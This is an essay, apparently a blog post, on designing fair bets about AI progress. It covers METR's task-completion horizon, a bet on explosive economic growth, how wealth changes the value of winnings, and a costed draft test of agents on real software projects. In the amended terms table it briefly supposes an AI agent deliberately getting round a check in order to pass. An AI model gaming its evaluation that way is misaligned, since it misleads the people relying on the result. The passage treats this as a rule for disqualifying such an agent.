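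Two people can bet on a result whenever they give it different probabilities, but the result may barely change either person's mind. For example, a sceptic might think there is a 10% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030. She gives METR's horizon a 90% chance of reaching some level if that is going to happen, and a 60% chance if it isn't. If the horizon reaches that level, her 10% should rise to only about 14%. If she had said 10% instead of 60%, the same result should raise it to 50%. A test is more useful the more each person's forecast of the result depends on who is right, and the forecast of the commenter who expected METR's trend to continue anyway hardly depended on that.

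Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) are unusually open about this in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. One way for Remmelt to win is for Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue to fall below $8.5 billion by the end of 2026. Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning. Marcus gave him 4%, mostly to allow for unusual events such as fraud bringing down one of the companies named in the bet. If Marcus lost, he would probably put it down to bad luck, perhaps correctly.

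**An early answer.** This condition is in tension with the previous one, because forecasts of the next few months tend to agree, since everyone can see the same models. Wyeth disagreed with little of what *AI 2027* said about 2025, and the predictions he was sure would fail were about later years. But a final answer in 2030 would come too late for anyone deciding now what to work on, so an earlier partial answer is a reasonable compromise. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance, and wished the company had also predicted the steps before it. Someone who gave the forecast 6% learns almost nothing if it fails. They could have learned more, and sooner, from a failed prediction about 2025 or 2026.

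**An agreed result.** Some vagueness is tolerable if the two sides trust each other or a judge. Wyeth covered unclear cases in one sentence, by offering to pay half. A precise rule can also go wrong. *Mantic Monday* defines "rulescuck" as slang for somebody who makes an otherwise correct bet but loses on a technicality. Its example is a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be "out of power", which the rules defined to include being prevented from fulfilling his duties. Read literally, that might include missing a meeting because he was stuck in a lift.

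The target must be relevant to both sides, which is the hardest condition to meet because they care about different things. Kokotajlo cares whether AI can speed up AI research, and being very bad at booking restaurants might not prevent that. Wyeth wanted to see new ideas. An indirect measure is good enough if both sides say beforehand that they will treat it as evidence. Kokotajlo and Wyeth did this, so their differences make good targets hard to find, but not impossible.

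### Terms that survive a dispute

The most carefully written bet between opponents is about economic growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others agreed in August 2026. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person grows by at least 15% in a year at any point up to the end of 2033. The two sides staked $60,000 and $240,000, which gives odds of 4 to 1.

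Growth counts only if it takes output 15% above its previous peak. Otherwise an economy that shrank from 100 to 85 and recovered the next year would qualify with 17.6% growth, despite being no richer than before. Only humans count toward the population, in case official statistics start to include AI systems. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the two sides wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions don't change the result. MacAskill's side can win as soon as a qualifying figure appears, while Moll's has to wait until early 2034.

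If the statistics office abandons the series, a neutral arbiter decides. This is the weakest term, because the two sides haven't yet chosen the arbiter. Once there is a dispute, each side will have a good idea which candidates would favour it, so it's better to choose one at the start.

Bets on METR's horizon need similar clauses. *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?*, another Manifold question, fixes the starting value at 40 minutes and the target at 80. It allows a successor organisation to do the measuring if its method is demonstrably equivalent, and it dates each result from the day the public could first use the model rather than the day METR published a score. *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* left traders asking whether it meant the 50% or the 80% horizon and how anyone would calculate the growth. One trader compared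 just two models, o3 and GPT-5, and got a doubling time of 6.5 months. Another pointed out that o3 had been above the trend, which makes any growth measured from it look slow.

A well-worded question can still fail if the test runs out of hard tasks. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* may be cancelled if METR stops publishing a headline figure and moves to benchmarks too different to compare. METR would most likely change its tasks because models had become too good for the old ones, so the clause could cancel the bet just when the believer was about to win. A fairer rule would count a score of "at least 16 hours" as reaching any target up to 16 hours and keep the old tasks in use until the bet ended.

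Sceptics have the opposite worry, that companies will train models for whatever test people bet on. In one LessWrong discussion, someone writing as an employee of a leading AI company said the company cared about long tasks, but not because of METR's benchmark. A member of METR's staff added that if the benchmark were driving investment, companies would be asking METR how to make models more agentic and aiming for a particular horizon in their roadmaps. These comments are mildly reassuring, but a test is still safer if its tasks are new and nobody outside has seen them.

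A bet on public models may resolve months after the ability exists. Jarred Sumner, for example, ported Bun with a model that the public couldn't yet use. That delay would matter to a believer who is worried about what happens inside AI companies, but a sceptic could fairly reply that nobody should have to pay out on a company's unverified claim.

### What the winnings are worth

Money is a poor incentive if one outcome changes the value of money. Each dollar that MacAskill's side stakes can win four, so the bet seems to be worth taking for anyone who thinks explosive growth is at least 20% likely. But in a world that has grown explosively, an extra dollar may be worth much less to the winner. If it is worth a fraction v of what it is worth today, the bet breaks even at a probability of

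p = 1 / (1 + 4v)

The break-even chance is 33% if v is one half and 71% if v is one tenth. Adjusting the stakes for inflation, as the growth bet does, doesn't help, because money would matter less to people who had become richer even if prices stayed the same. The discount also makes losing matter less to Moll's side. The odds of 4 to 1 therefore don't show that anybody thinks the chance is 20%.

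People who expect AI to kill everyone or to make money irrelevant have even less to gain from a bet. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said he would take money in 2033 if AGI hadn't arrived by then, but couldn't see why anyone would offer it to him. The usual solution is a loan. The sceptic pays the believer $1,000 now, and the believer repays it with a premium if nothing drastic has happened by the deadline. A believer who gives drastic change a 20% chance would break even, ignoring interest, by promising $1,250, since 80% of 1,250 is 1,000. The commenter objected that a seven-year loan to a stranger in another country, with no way to make them repay, amounts to a gift.

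Barnett and Besiroglu also thought incentives were weak over long periods, and offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. The growth bet relies on honour rather than money held by a third party, but reputation probably matters more than cash in such bets. Wyeth conceded in public, which was a bigger loss to him than the money, and Kokotajlo replied that he was sad to have won.

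### Good reasons to say no

A sceptic's refusal to bet on METR's horizon may be consistent with his views, even if it looks evasive. On LessWrong, one participant said he would bet on a horizon of at least eight hours by 2027, but he also thought, with about 80% confidence, that language models weren't on a path to AGI. He expected them to keep improving by reusing solutions to problems that people had already solved. Somebody with that view should refuse to treat the horizon as a test of AGI, because he expects it to rise whether or not he is right about AGI.

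In a related argument, Wyeth's essay argued that inventing an important new idea can take a person anywhere from a month to the length of a PhD, so METR's original trend pointed to human-level AI somewhere between 2030 and 2040. An earlier date requires assuming that AI coders will greatly speed up the research that leads to AGI. That in turn assumes that fast trial and error on current methods leads to AGI, which he doubted and which a better score alone can't settle.

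Believers have an equally good reason to reject the tests that sceptics prefer. Wyeth said that seeing AI produce novel insights would change his mind more than anything else. A commenter replied that very few people ever produce a novel insight at the forefront of a field, so AI might not do so until it was already extremely close to AGI. If the believers are right, anyone who waited for that result would have it too late to prepare.

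They can also object to tests set in ordinary workplaces. An agent may fail there because nobody gave it a password or explained what a customer wanted, which may have little to do with whether it can speed up research at an AI company. In her follow-up, Cotra wrote that many such tests are based on the expectation that a technology becomes a little useful, then more useful, long before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. She had some sympathy for this expectation because she was getting almost no use out of AI herself, but Kokotajlo argues that AI might not follow this pattern for most people.

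Either side can fairly reject a proposed test if it offers an alternative. Someone who rejects every test but stays just as confident isn't making a forecast that anyone can check.

### A draft criterion

Real work that outsiders choose and judge might satisfy more people on both sides. The terms below are only an illustration, and nobody has offered or accepted them.

- Thirty unpublished software projects each take an expert about 40 hours.
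- The agent gets a written brief and no other help.
- It has one week per project and can spend up to $6,000, the cost of 40 hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour.
- The maintainers of the software review the result, mixed with human work, without knowing who wrote what.
- The believer wins if they accept at least 15 of the 30 projects from a publicly available model by the end of 2027.

The two sides should expect quite different results. METR's benchmark suggests that the best models already complete about half of 40-hour tasks. If their horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, and success declines with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.5, they would complete about 85% by the end of 2027, or 25 of the 30 projects. Extending the October rates in OpenAI's records to 40-hour tasks gives only about 13%. If the horizon on that work keeps doubling every five months, the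 rate would reach about 35% by the deadline, or 10 or 11 projects. Both calculations extrapolate far from limited data, but their results differ enough to make the test worth running.

Thirty projects are just enough to separate those two forecasts. If the maintainers accept exactly half, the 95% interval for the agent's true success rate runs from about 33% to 67%. An agent with a true rate of 35% would win the bet by luck about 7% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would lose it about 3% of the time.

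Having experts do the same projects would cost $180,000 (30 projects × 40 hours × $150 an hour). Estimating how long each project would take would save this money, but single estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three or four, and a sceptic who lost could say that the projects had really been ten-hour jobs.

### Both sides object

A sceptic will first ask who picked the projects. An organiser looking for 30 jobs with clear briefs will tend to find tidy ones, and the test becomes another benchmark. To prevent this, the arbiter could ask software teams for everything they plan to do in the next three months and choose projects from those plans at random. Teams could remove a project only for a reason agreed beforehand, such as confidential customer data.

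The sceptic will also ask whose working time the 40 hours refers to. Newman's 2023 version specified an engineer who already knew the codebase, and he later used figures that put such people at 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers. The experts should therefore be people who already work on the software. This makes the test much harder, so a believer might want a lower pass mark in return.

Thirty separate projects also don't test whether an agent can handle the consequences of its own earlier decisions, which is close to what Newman wanted to measure. The arbiter could instead use 15 codebases with two projects each, and start the second project from the code the agent left after the first. This would cost no more, but two projects in the same codebase will tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the interval around 50% would widen to between 27% and 73%.

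The believer will probably object most to the maintainers' strictness. Maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of patches that people had written, so 15 out of 30 might be close to human performance. Since the experts do the same projects anyway, the pass mark can depend on their results. For example, the agent might need three-quarters as many acceptances as the experts, which means 15 if the experts get 20. This makes the result noisier. With 30 projects on each side, the difference in acceptance rates has a margin of error of up to about 25 percentage points.

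Human engineers can ask what a vague brief means, and the believer will want the agent to be able to ask too. The engineers and the agent could both send written questions and get one round of comments on their work. The sceptic will worry that a helpful maintainer will end up doing the planning, so the arbiter should limit this help to an hour per project, record the answers, and pass them on without saying who asked.

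The amended terms look like this:

| Term | First draft | Amended |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of projects | By the organiser | Random draw from work that teams already plan to do |
| Who sets the 40 hours | An expert | Engineers who already know the software |
| Continuity | 30 separate projects | 15 codebases, two successive projects each |
| Help | A written brief | The brief, plus up to an hour of answers and comments |
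| Pass mark | 15 of 30 | Three-quarters of the experts' total |
| Models | Public only | Also unreleased ones, if the arbiter can run them |
| Cheating | Not mentioned | A project fails if the agent deliberately got round a check |

Paying two reviewers for four hours each on all 60 results would add $72,000, and the hour of help would add another $9,000. With the experts' pay and the agent's full budget, the total would be about $440,000, which is more than the two sides of the growth bet staked combined. Two people who disagree online won't pay that, so an AI company or a charity would have to.

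A sceptic who cares about new ideas could accept every term and still object that a week of planned engineering rarely needs any. Reserving ten of the projects for open-ended research wouldn't help much, since five successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 24% to 76%. A believer could object that failure on ordinary companies' software would hardly change his view of AI research. Before anyone spends the money, each side should write down how likely it thinks the agent is to pass, and when it would expect an automated coder after a pass and after a failure. If one side's two dates are nearly the same, that side needs a different test.

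The two sides can reuse the growth bet's rule for close calls. If the agent scores within three projects of the pass mark, the arbiter draws another 30 projects and counts all 60. That would double the cost and narrow the interval around 50% to 38–62%, or slightly wider because the projects come in pairs. If the agent is still within three projects of the new pass mark, the two sides split the stakes.
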